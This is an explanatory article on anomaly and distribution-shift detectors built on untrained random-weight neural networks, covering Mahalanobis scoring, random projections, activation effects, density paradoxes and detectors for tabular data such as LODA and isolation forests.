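# Untrained neural networks as detectors of distribution shift and anomalies

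## What an untrained network measures and how reliability is judged

An untrained neural network keeps the random weights it started with. Each of its layers multiplies its input by a table of these weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as setting every negative value to zero. Training would adjust the weights to suit a task. Even without training, the network turns each input into a list of numbers, and always the same list for the same input, so people can compare the lists to look for inputs that stand out.

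In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 47 numerical datasets to test a detector based on this idea and found no statistically significant gap between it and the leading trained detectors. On photographs of industrial parts, it performed worse than the best detectors that use networks pretrained on other data. How reliable such a detector is depends on what its numbers measure.

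### A camera above a conveyor belt

Suppose a camera photographs every steel nut that leaves a machine. Engineers collect 500 photographs of good nuts as the reference set, the data they treat as normal and compare everything else with. If a cracked nut then passes under the camera, its photograph is an anomaly, a single input that departs from the reference set. If someone replaces the lamp and every later photograph is a little darker, the whole population of photographs has changed, which is a distribution shift. The crack can be detected by judging one photograph, but the lighting change has to be judged from a batch because no single photograph looks odd.

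*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the points x where p(x), the probability density of normal data, is at or below some small threshold. Nobody knows p for photographs of nuts. The engineers have 500 samples from it, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value. Turning a good nut slightly may change thousands of these values, while a hairline crack may change a few dozen.

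Detectors therefore tend to work on an embedding, the list of numbers (features) that a network produces for an input. A well-trained network's embedding may change little with the angle and a lot with the crack. Random weights don't guarantee this, so the central question is whether the crack is still detectable in an untrained network's embedding.

### Map, score and threshold

A detector of this kind has three parts: a fixed map, a score and a threshold. The map turns the photograph into an embedding, and the score reduces the embedding to one number, which is larger for more unusual inputs. The detector raises an alarm when that number exceeds the threshold.

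For batches, a two-sample test replaces the score. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used several maps, including an untrained encoder, the compressing half of a network designed to compress and restore images. The encoder reduced each image to 32 numbers. A test then compared those numbers between an old batch and a new one, and raised an alarm when a difference that large would arise less than 5% of the time between batches from the same population. Such a test could detect the new lamp, but it can't show whether any particular nut is anomalous.

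For single inputs a common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures how far an embedding z lies from the reference mean μ, in units of the reference set's own spread in each direction:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Take a network that gives only two features per photograph. Over the good nuts the mean is (50, 30), each feature has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), and the covariance between them is 3.2. The correlation is then 0.8, so photographs with a high first feature mostly have a high second one too. The inverse matrix is

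$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{5.76}\begin{pmatrix}4&-3.2\\-3.2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Consider two new photographs, A at (52, 32) and B at (52, 28). Both are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean. For A, D² is (16 + 16 − 25.6) / 5.76 = 1.11, so D is 1.05. For B, D² is (16 + 16 + 25.6) / 5.76 = 10, so D is 3.16. B scores three times as high because it breaks the pattern that links the two features. Checking each feature separately would pass both photographs, because each feature is only one standard deviation from its mean.

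Real embeddings have more features. With 512 features and 500 reference photographs, Σ has no inverse, so the formula can't be applied directly. Yi and colleagues make Σ invertible by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry.

They also point out that the distance stays the same when all the data are multiplied by any invertible matrix W, random or otherwise. The mean becomes Wμ, the covariance becomes WΣWᵀ, and W cancels out of the formula, so photographs A and B would still score 1.05 and 3.16. A purely linear random layer that loses no information therefore does not change this score, apart from side effects of the repair just described. Any real change has to come from the non-linear steps or from the loss of dimensions.

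### How to read an AUROC

Most studies evaluate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. In an example with five nuts, the three good ones score 1.0, 1.4 and 2.9, and the two cracked ones score 2.2 and 3.2. The cracked nut scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one cracked and one good nut, so the AUROC is 83%.

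With a threshold of 2.0, the detector catches both cracked nuts but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 3.0 avoids the false alarm but misses one cracked nut. The AUROC is 83% at both thresholds because it depends only on how the detector ranks the nuts. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) objects to studies that report only global figures like this one, because they rely on optimisation after the fact, which validated production software cannot use.

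AUROC is still useful for comparing parts of a detector. Yi and colleagues kept one set of random image features and changed only the score, and AUROC rose from 71.2% with straight-line distance to 90.4% with Mahalanobis distance. Much of a random network's apparent performance can therefore come from the statistical method used to score its features.

### Three uses of randomness

Several quite different methods are called "untrained". The quickest way to tell them apart is to check which weights changed after random initialization, and on what data.

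The detector described so far uses a frozen random embedding. None of its weights are trained, and the reference set supplies only the mean and the covariance. Sejong University's *UNN4AD* (2026) is a public implementation for numerical tables. *Sparse Random Neural Networks for Online Anomaly Detection on Sensor Nodes*, by Leroux and Simoens, describes a variant that turns each input into a string of +1s and −1s and compares it with a running average of earlier strings.

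Random network distillation adds a second network, and that one does train. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, froze a random target network f and trained a predictor to copy its outputs on familiar data, by minimising

$$\lVert \hat f(x;\theta)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for the predictor's weights. The error that remains on a new input is the novelty score. The target's outputs need no meaning, since they only give the predictor something to copy. Everything depends on the copy being good near the training data and bad elsewhere. Burda and colleagues built the method for software agents in video games, which earned a bonus for reaching screens where the error was large. They found it crucial to rescale the inputs first, because frozen weights cannot adjust to the scale of a new dataset and the embedding may otherwise hardly vary. The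 same caution applies to any frozen random map.

The deep image prior works in the opposite direction, from noise to image. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) fed a fixed block of noise into a randomly initialised generator and adjusted its weights until the output resembled one given picture. The network reproduced natural images quickly and scrambled pixels or pure noise slowly. Stopping early therefore gave a cleaned-up picture, and a detector can use the remaining difference between the output and the original as its score. All the weights may change, but they are fitted only to that one image. Ulyanov and colleagues call such networks untrained because they are not trained on a collection of images, and Leng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Untrained neural networks in data-scarce smart manufacturing*, use the term for this whole family. Under a stricter definition,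 which requires that the weights are never fitted to any data, the network is untrained only at the start.

"Training-free" methods can still rely on a trained network. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, take features from DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on a large collection of images, and fit a simple statistical model to as little as one normal photograph. The label is accurate because they train no network themselves, but the anomalies their detector can find depend on what DINOv2 had already learned. The version they use has 1.14 billion parameters, compared with 0.33 million in the random image network of Yi and colleagues, who insist on the distinction and call their own approach "prior-to-learning". *Untrained Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection by using 3D Point Cloud Data* (2025) uses "untrained" in another sense, for methods that need no reference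 set of normal examples.

### Why leave a network untrained

The plainest reason to leave a network untrained is that it saves time and memory. Yi and colleagues' detector for tabular data took between 1/38 and 1/6,824 as long to prepare as trained neural detectors, even though it ran on an ordinary processor and they ran on graphics chips. Leroux and Simoens were targeting small sensor devices, which also have little memory. Their random weights don't need to be stored, because they can be regenerated from the seed (the number that fixes the random draw).

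Photographs of defects are rare and expensive because factories try not to make defective parts, as Leng and colleagues note. A frozen random network needs no photographs of defects and no outside images, but it does need the reference set of 500 good nuts. Any peculiarity in that set affects the mean and the covariance.

An untrained network avoids the biases that a pretrained network carries over from its training data, but its design introduces others. Ulyanov and colleagues used an untrained network to reconstruct images from the internal values of a trained image classifier, because a learned reconstruction tool might have added details from its own training data. Yet their main finding was that the architecture alone favours natural-looking images before any learning. When Yi and colleagues rescaled each record of a table separately inside the network, AUROC fell by 5.7 percentage points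 compared with no rescaling. Such rescaling removes each record's overall magnitude, which in a table may be what makes a record abnormal.

Untrained networks are also useful as baselines, even when they are poor detectors. If a trained detector barely beats an untrained one on the same data, the training has contributed little.

### Five questions for any detector

Before trusting a detector's alarms, an engineer would want to know more than whether it has a high AUROC on a benchmark. Five questions cover most of the rest.

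1. What does it detect? A crack, a missing thread and a darker lamp are different problems, and a good average is compatible with failure on one of them. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) uses a broken nut to illustrate a low-level anomaly, one that shows in texture or pixels. A high-level or semantic anomaly is the wrong kind of object, such as a dog among cats.

2. What does it miss? Ruff and colleagues observe that a dog with catlike fur can be closer to a cat, pixel by pixel, than two cats are to each other, so catching it takes features that capture what a cat is. Random weights have had no chance to acquire any. Compression loses things too: Rabanser and colleagues call it trivial to construct a shift that leaves the reduced data unchanged, though they suspect such shifts are very rare when no adversary is at work. Distillation has a blind spot of its own. Jeong,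 Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained a predictor on points around a circle and found scores in the empty middle about as low as on the circle itself.

3. Would another seed give the same answer? Yi and colleagues averaged five seeds, and their image-level AUROC varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. That is reassuring about the average and says little about a given nut, since two draws can have equal AUROC and flag different nuts.

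4. Does anyone know the false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags? Engineers can score good nuts that they kept out of the reference set and place the threshold where 1% of them exceed it. The 1% holds while tomorrow's good nuts resemble today's. Leroux and Simoens warn that wear and sensor drift push false alarms up over time. Continual updating of the reference helps, but if a machine degrades slowly the reference degrades with it, and the detector may miss the fault until too late.

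5. Is what it flags what matters? A fingerprint on a sound nut is unusual and harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a real difference between the training and test halves of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: the sixes in the training half lean slightly to the right. Their check rated the difference harmless to a digit classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones they needed true labels for some of the most unusual images, and no embedding, random or trained, supplies those.

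## What random layers preserve and what they lose

A random layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights, then applies a nonlinear function. When the multiplication produces fewer numbers than the input had, it is a random projection. Mathematicians understand random projections well, so they are the easiest place to start.

### Distances between points

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984, n points can move into far fewer dimensions with little change in the distances between them. Fix a tolerance ε, such as 20%. Some linear map f into k dimensions, with k of the order of (ln n)/ε², then satisfies

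$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2\le\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

for every pair of points x and y. This is the version in Larsen and Nelson (2016), *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in k, so the answer is the same for 10,000 thumbnails as for 10,000 large photographs.

A random matrix can serve as f. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) sketches the standard argument. Let G be a matrix with k rows whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k, and let u be the unit vector pointing from x towards y. Each of the k coordinates of Gu is Gaussian with variance 1/k, so the squared length of Gu has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/k). The probability that it differs from 1 by more than ε is at most 2exp(−ckε²), where c is a constant.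 Among 10,000 points there are about 50 million pairs, and k must be large enough that these probabilities, summed over all pairs, come to less than 1. Because each probability falls exponentially as k grows, k only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs.

Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from an explicit bound:

$$k\ge\frac{24\ln n}{3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3}$$

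For 10,000 points and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 24 × 9.21 / 0.104, or about 2,100 dimensions. Their refinement reduces this by 13% to 30%, which still leaves well over a thousand. The untrained encoder of Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 numbers per image, and the formula gives no guarantee for that many dimensions at any tolerance below 100%. With k = 32, the squared distances have a relative standard deviation √(2/k) of 25%, and about four in ten are off by more than 20%.

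A cleverer map would not need many fewer dimensions. Larsen and Nelson proved that for some sets of points, any embedding, even a nonlinear one, needs at least on the order of (ln n)/ε² dimensions over nearly the whole useful range of ε. Jain settled the exact order by replacing ln n with ln(2 + ε²n), using a construction that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied. In the example above, this lowers the factor from 9.2 to 6.0, ignoring constants. But Jain builds the map with a random walk that adapts to the particular points, whereas a frozen network has its weights before any data arrive.

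### The cost of projecting

A detector only needs anomalies to stay further from the reference mean than normal inputs. This is a weaker requirement than preserving every distance, and one can calculate directly how much a projection reduces the contrast between anomalies and normal inputs.

Suppose normal inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in each of D directions (isotropic noise), and anomalies are the same except for an added fixed vector δ. Let the score be the squared distance from zero. For normal inputs, the score has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). Adding δ raises the mean score by ‖δ‖², so the signal-to-noise ratio is ‖δ‖²/√(2D).

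Now project onto k random directions at right angles to one another. The noise still has variance 1 in each of them, so the score's standard deviation becomes √(2k). The shift loses more. A vector of length 1 has D squared coordinates that sum to 1, so a random direction picks up 1/D of its squared length on average, and k directions pick up k/D. *Sampling, Metric Entropy and Dimensionality Reduction* uses the same step in its proof of the lemma, where the 2013 paper rescales projected lengths by √(D/k) to make up for the shrinkage. The new ratio is

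$$\frac{(k/D)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2k}}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{D}}\cdot\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2D}}$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A random layer that reduces them to 32 multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √(32/3,072), or 0.10. A shift of three standard deviations of the noise shrinks to 0.3, and the AUROC falls from about 98% to about 58%. Testing images in larger batches can make up for this loss. The signal in the squared distance of the batch average grows in proportion to batch size, so roughly ten times as many images restore the original ratio.

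### Which shifts survive

Photographs of nuts vary more in some of the 3,072 directions than in others. If the good nuts and the anomalies together vary in only 20 directions, a random projection to 32 dimensions is one-to-one on those directions, so it preserves the Mahalanobis distance exactly. Jain's proof relies on the related fact that points spanning few enough dimensions have an exact embedding.

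Most data lie between these cases, and how much of a shift a random layer preserves depends on the shift's direction. Every random feature mixes all the original directions, and those with the most variance dominate the mixture. Photographs A and B had squared Mahalanobis distances of 1.11 and 10, and B departs from the mean in a direction where good nuts hardly vary. After projection onto a single random direction, A's squared distance falls on average to 0.83, three quarters of its original value, while B's falls to 2.5, one quarter. Projection therefore reduces the distance most for the kind of anomaly that the Mahalanobis distance is best at catching.

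Some shifts disappear completely. A linear map from d to k dimensions has a null space, the set of directions it sends to zero. *A Derandomized Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010) notes that this set has dimension d − k if the map uses all k output dimensions. With d = 3,072 and k = 32, an image can change in 3,040 independent directions without altering the embedding. A shift that doesn't depend on the matrix will almost never lie entirely inside the null space, but anyone who knows the seed can compute one that does. Adding nonlinear functions doesn't remove the problem, because no continuous map into fewer dimensions is one-to-one. Some pairs of different inputs therefore share an embedding, and a process that starts to produce one in place of the other goes undetected.

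Keeping all the dimensions isn't enough either, because the score is a single number. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, apart from degenerate cases, any detector that scores inputs one at a time does no better than guessing on some shifted distributions. Their construction keeps the distribution of scores the same but changes the relative probabilities of inputs that share a score. The detector then flags shifted inputs exactly as often as normal ones. The result applies to both trained and untrained detectors, so a claim to detect anomalies is incomplete unless it specifies which anomalies.

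### Why a linear layer adds nothing

An invertible random matrix W, as noted earlier, cancels out of the Mahalanobis distance. In full, the squared distance after W is

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}W^{\top}\,(W\Sigma W^{\top})^{-1}\,W(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Stacking linear layers only gives another linear layer. Widening the layer makes no difference either, since 512 linear features computed from a table with 8 columns still vary in only 8 directions.

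The small constant λ that Yi and colleagues add to the diagonal of Σ breaks this invariance. Scoring after W is then equivalent to scoring the original data with Σ + λ(WᵀW)⁻¹, so the random matrix W determines how much is added in each direction. For λ = 1, photograph B's distance drops from 3.16 to 2.11 and A's from 1.05 to 0.99. If both features are halved first, which would not change the distances without λ, the two distances become 1.29 and 0.85. Yi and colleagues use much smaller constants, 0.001 for tables and 0.01 for images, but even these dominate in any direction where the features' variance is smaller.

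Architecture can matter too. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so a detector can score each position against its own reference instead of scoring the whole image at once. When an untrained network outperforms the exact Mahalanobis distance on the raw data, the improvement must come from the nonlinearity, the regularisation or the architecture, and measuring how much each contributes requires experiments.

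### How a LeakyReLU turns spread into a shifted mean

The nonlinear function in Yi and colleagues' detector is the LeakyReLU, which leaves positive values as they are and multiplies negative ones by a small number α, here 0.01. Written another way,

$$\sigma_\alpha(u)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,u+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,|u|$$

The absolute value makes the average output depend on how widely the inputs spread. Averaging over abnormal inputs U_A and normal inputs U_N gives Yi and colleagues' identity:

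$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\alpha(U_A)]-\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\alpha(U_N)]=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[U_A]-\mathbb{E}[U_N]\big)+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}|U_A|-\mathbb{E}|U_N|\big)$$

Suppose that for good nuts the value entering the LeakyReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that scratches add independent noise, also of variance 1. The mean stays at 0, but the average absolute value rises from √(2/π), or 0.80, to 1.13. This raises the average output by 0.495 × 0.33, or 0.16. A test that compares only averages could therefore detect the scratches after the LeakyReLU but not before it.

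The benefit is less obvious for the Mahalanobis distance, because that score already responds to extra spread. In this example, a scratched nut's expected squared score exceeds a good nut's by 1.00 before the LeakyReLU and by 1.08 after it. But the scores also vary more after it, so the separation, which Yi and colleagues measure as the gap divided by the combined scatter of the scores, falls from 0.32 to 0.21. They don't establish that this ratio improves in general and turn to experiments instead.

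Nonlinearity helps much more when the normal data are curved. Suppose the normal points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the shape on which random network distillation had its blind spot. The reference mean is the empty centre, so the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and is wrongly scored as the most normal point, while every point on the circle has a distance of 1.41. Replacing the coordinates x and y with the four features max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, y) and max(0, −y) corrects this. The function max(0, u) is the ReLU, a LeakyReLU with α = 0. The four features sum to |x| + |y|, which varies little around the circle, with a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 0.12, but equals 0 at the centre. The centre therefore has a distance of 10.2, while points on the circle have distances of about 2.

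These weights keep the arithmetic short, but a wide random layer has the same property because the average of many random ReLU features is proportional to a point's distance from the origin. Rescaling each record separately would remove both that distance and the effect, which may be part of why it hurt Yi and colleagues' detector on tabular data.

### Angles shrink with every layer

The ReLU also pulls inputs together. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between two inputs: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles. A wide, purely linear random layer leaves ρ nearly unchanged, which is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma again. After a wide, fully connected random layer with ReLU, the cosine is close to

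$$\rho_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}$$

*A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (Nachum, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) traces this formula to Cho and Saul (2009) and two later papers. It can be checked by hand for inputs at right angles, because a random neuron's values for the two inputs are then independent Gaussians X and Y. The average of max(0, X) is 1/√(2π), so the average product of the two outputs is 1/(2π). The average of max(0, X)² is 1/2. Dividing the average product by this gives 1/π, or 0.318, which is the cosine of about 71°. The angle falls below 90° because ReLU outputs are never negative, so all embeddings lean towards a common direction.

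Feeding 0.318 back into the formula gives a cosine of 0.494, or an angle of about 60°. The angle is about 43° after five layers and 29° after ten. Nachum and colleagues note that in the limit of infinite depth, a whole dataset collapses onto a single line.

The collapse directly degrades cosine similarity but affects the Mahalanobis distance less. The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which removes much of the common direction, and divides by the remaining variation, so an exact calculation could stretch small differences out again. The constant λ limits this because it swamps differences that have shrunk too far. Depth therefore makes an untrained detector worse unless normalisation between the layers counteracts the collapse.

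Photographs behave better than the formula suggests. Nachum and colleagues passed 200 random pairs of images from each of several standard collections through one random convolutional layer with 100 filters and ReLU. For Gaussian test data the cosines followed the curve above. For photographs of clothing, animals and everyday objects they stayed close to where they had started. Natural images contain large patches of nearly uniform colour compared with the size of a filter. Where a filter covers a uniform patch in both images, the two patches are parallel, and parallel inputs don't contract. Nachum and colleagues proved the result for a simplified model of black and white images with large patches. Their bounds for any input are

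$$\max(\rho,0)\le\rho_{\text{out}}\le\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

so two images at right angles end up between 60° and 90° apart. In the simplified model the distortion arises only along boundaries between patches. A hairline crack consists of little else, so the near-perfect preservation of whole-image angles says little about whether the crack survives.

### A bias towards simple functions

Random weights might seem likely to produce random, jagged functions of the input. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found the opposite for the most common designs. They drew random weights for small networks with two inputs and one output, evaluated each network on a regular grid, and treated the resulting values as a greyscale picture. They then measured how complex the picture was in several ways. One was its average frequency, with f̃(k) the strength of the component of frequency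 k:

$$C=\frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

The other measures were the order of the polynomials needed to describe it and how well it compressed, and all the measures agreed closely. Nearly all fully connected ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. The same networks can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

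The bias comes from the components, so a designer can change it.

| Effect on complexity | Component |
|---|---|
| Lowers it | ReLU and similar functions, small weights, layer normalisation, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) |
| No effect | Width, size of the bias terms |
| Raises it | Tanh, Gaussian or sine functions, large weights, depth, multiplying features by one another |

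The effect of depth is strong for tanh and sine and nearly absent for plain ReLU. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training. The pattern also appeared beyond toy networks when the team gave untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, one random token each and let them generate 100 more. Over 1,000 random draws, the sequences were fairly simple and repetitive. Replacing the model's usual activation with ReLU made them simpler, while sine or tanh made them more complex.

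This bias mostly helps a detector. If the features change slowly as the input changes, two good nuts that differ slightly get similar embeddings, and sensor noise does not set off alarms. But the same bias makes the detector insensitive to rules that depend on fine distinctions. Teney and colleagues trained networks on a task where the answer depends on the remainder of a sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. The ReLU network learned only the version with the slowest variation, while some networks with suitably scaled tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned all three. An untrained ReLU layer is even less likely to capture such a rule. If the normal records in a table all satisfy a checksum, a record that breaks it will look ordinary. Frequency here means how fast the output changes as the input changes, not how fine the detail is within a picture. Generators fitted to one image have a separate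 frequency bias of that second kind.

### The choice of representation

The score of the point at the centre of the circle went from the most normal to the most abnormal, although the data did not change. The four ReLU features contain exactly the same information as the two coordinates, since x is max(0, x) minus max(0, −x). *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that when the score is a probability density, an invertible change of representation can change which points count as anomalous, even if the density model is perfect.

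They were responding to a puzzle. Models that estimate densities, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers. Many researchers blamed errors in the models. Le Lan and Dinh asked what would happen if the model were perfect. Their tool is the rule for how a density changes under an invertible re-encoding f:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

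Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together, so a suitable f can produce almost any pattern of densities. Le Lan and Dinh proved that for any continuous score s that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible re-encoding under which the density at every point equals s. It only needs to replace one coordinate with the running integral of p/s along that coordinate. They also proved that an invertible map can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution, by rotating a small region around the midpoint between them.

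Their example with pixels needs no specially designed map. In an image of 125 by 125 pixels, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and a very few are one particular dark grey. The white pixels fall within a tiny range of colours and the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so both have a density near 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001, so only the grey counts as anomalous by density, although people pick out the white pixels as odd.

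Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs explicit prior knowledge about anomalies. One way to supply it is to divide the density of normal data by the density of an assumed background. The determinant then cancels, so the ratio does not depend on the encoding, but choosing the background requires guessing what anomalies look like.

Their theorems concern densities and maps constructed to make detection fail. A random network isn't constructed for that purpose, but its design still affects which inputs count as far away. The Mahalanobis distance is unchanged only by linear re-encoding, so it depends on the activation function, the normalisation and the seed, which are chosen rather than fitted to the data. Learned features don't avoid this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only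 on the normal classes cannot be expected to recognise inputs from outside them.

Zhang and colleagues reject the claim that a perfect model would fail on the familiar examples. They argue that a house number would never appear among samples from the population behind CIFAR-10, however many one drew, so its true density there is zero. A perfect model would assign it zero density, and no invertible re-encoding could make that density positive. On this view, the failures come from the model's errors. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal data.

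Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also find it very plausible that photographs and house numbers don't overlap, but they don't attribute the failure to a generally poor fit. Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can give them very high density in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. This would explain why the model never generates such images. They therefore flag an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but the model allows variation in unusually few directions around it. With CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as anomalies, this raised one model's AUROC from 6.3% to 93.6%. With celebrity faces as anomalies, the AUROC rose only from 39.1% to 65.5%.

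*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) offers another explanation, based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It builds on a formula for the average log-density of normal data minus that of anomalies. One term is the anomalies' entropy minus the normal data's, so even a well-fitted model can give low-entropy anomalies high densities. When Kim and Yoon added a little noise to the house numbers, detection became almost perfect. In practice the anomalies aren't known in advance, so their detector adds more noise to inputs that a pretrained network rates as less similar to the reference set. It performed about as well when the density model received only the noise, without the image. Detection therefore depended mainly on the pretrained network's similarity ratings, which fits Le Lan and Dinh's view that anomaly detection requires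 prior knowledge.

The argument from separate populations is also weaker for an untrained network that reduces dimensions. Even if photographs and house numbers never coincide as images, some may have the same embeddings once the network reduces 3,072 values to 32. Zhang and colleagues proved that when two populations overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, however well it models the normal population.

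## Random-projection detectors for numerical data

Untrained detectors have come closest to matching trained ones on numerical tables, with one record per row and one measurement per column. For example, the factory might keep a table of nine measurements for each nut, including weight, width and thread depth. Researchers have tried several ways of scoring random combinations of the columns. The simplest counts how often each combination occurs.

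### Histograms of random sums

Pevný (2016), in *Loda*, built a detector from many weak ones, each of which looks at a single random sum of a few columns. The name stands for "lightweight on-line detector of anomalies". *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018) sets out the algorithm. From d columns, LODA picks √d at random, gives each of them a weight from a standard normal distribution and gives the others a weight of zero. With nine columns, one such sum might be 0.8 × weight − 1.1 × width + 0.3 × thread depth. Each of the 500 reference nuts now has one number, and LODA makes a histogram of them. It repeats this for T different sums, often 100, and scores a new record x by

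$$f(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(w_t^{\top}x)$$

where w_t holds the weights of sum t and p_t is the density that its histogram gives. Suppose the bins are 0.5 wide. A nut that falls in a bin with 200 of the 500 reference nuts has a density of 0.8 there and adds 0.22 to the total. A nut that shares its bin with only one reference nut has a density of 0.004 and adds 5.5.

Because many of the projection weights are zero, each histogram uses only some of the columns. If the scale breaks and a nut has no recorded weight, about two thirds of the histograms can still score it. LODA can also point to the cause of an alarm by comparing the histograms that use a column with those that don't. Each histogram is a set of counts, so it is easy to update as new records arrive.

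The same sparsity makes LODA weak at detecting broken relationships between columns. For example, a nut's weight and width may each be ordinary but not go together. Only sums that include both columns can reveal this. When each sum uses three of nine columns, about 8 of the 100 sums include both. With 100 columns, only about one sum does. LODA then averages over all the histograms, which dilutes the signal from those few.

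LODA came 14th of 17 detectors by average rank when *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compared them on the 47 numerical datasets of ADBench, a standard benchmark. LODA's mean AUROC was 65.5%, while an even simpler detector, which makes one histogram for each original column without mixing columns, averaged 74.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LODA's random mixing, but it provides no evidence that the mixing helped.

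### Isolation forests on random networks

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the others. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of records, picks a random column and a random value within that column's range, and splits the sample there. It keeps splitting until every record is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit. Anomalies tend to be alone after few cuts. If h is a record's average number of cuts over all the trees, and C is the expected average for a sample of the size each tree starts with, the score is 2^(−h/C). A typical record scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many cuts scores 0.71.

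Each cut in an isolation forest uses only one column. In *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) show that when anomalies lie inside a ring of normal records, isolating one can take as many cuts as isolating a normal record. They pass the table through 50 random networks and grow six trees on each network's outputs, for 300 trees in all, with 256 records per tree. A straight cut through a nonlinear feature is a curved cut through the original data, so some of the networks will make the anomalies inside the ring easier to isolate. They also multiply the score by the average distance between the record's values and the cutting values along its path, because a small distance suggests that the cut went through a crowded region.

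To save time, the 50 networks in each layer share one random weight matrix W₀. Network i uses the entrywise product of W₀ and pᵢqᵢᵀ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are short random vectors. This cut the total preparation time on ten datasets from 951 seconds to 129.

On those ten datasets, Deep Isolation Forest averaged an AUROC of 92.5%, against 83.6% for the ordinary isolation forest and 88.9% for the best of four ensembles of trained networks. Almost all of the gain came from the random networks, since the method still reached 92.0% without the distance weighting. When Xu and colleagues replaced the random features with features from trained networks, average performance fell. They think the trained networks in an ensemble were too similar, while random networks each expose different anomalies.

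Yi and colleagues found the opposite order on ADBench, with 76.2% for Deep Isolation Forest and 79.8% for the ordinary one. The choice of data may explain part of this difference. Four of Xu and colleagues' ten datasets come from a single collection of network traffic, and the average gain was 16 percentage points on those four and 4 on the other six. The two teams also prepared the reference data differently, and neither tested which difference mattered. An ordinary isolation forest reached 81.1% when Yi and colleagues ran it on their own random features, so random features don't necessarily hurt an isolation forest.

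### Mahalanobis distance on random features

Ryu, Yu and Seo (2024), in *Can Untrained Neural Networks Detect Anomalies?*, replaced the trees with a single formula. They passed each record through a random network with several layers and scored the output by its Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean. According to Yi and colleagues, who include Ryu and Seo, the original tests covered only a few tables and two sets of small images flattened into rows. Sejong University released the code in April 2026, with a script to run it on ADBench.

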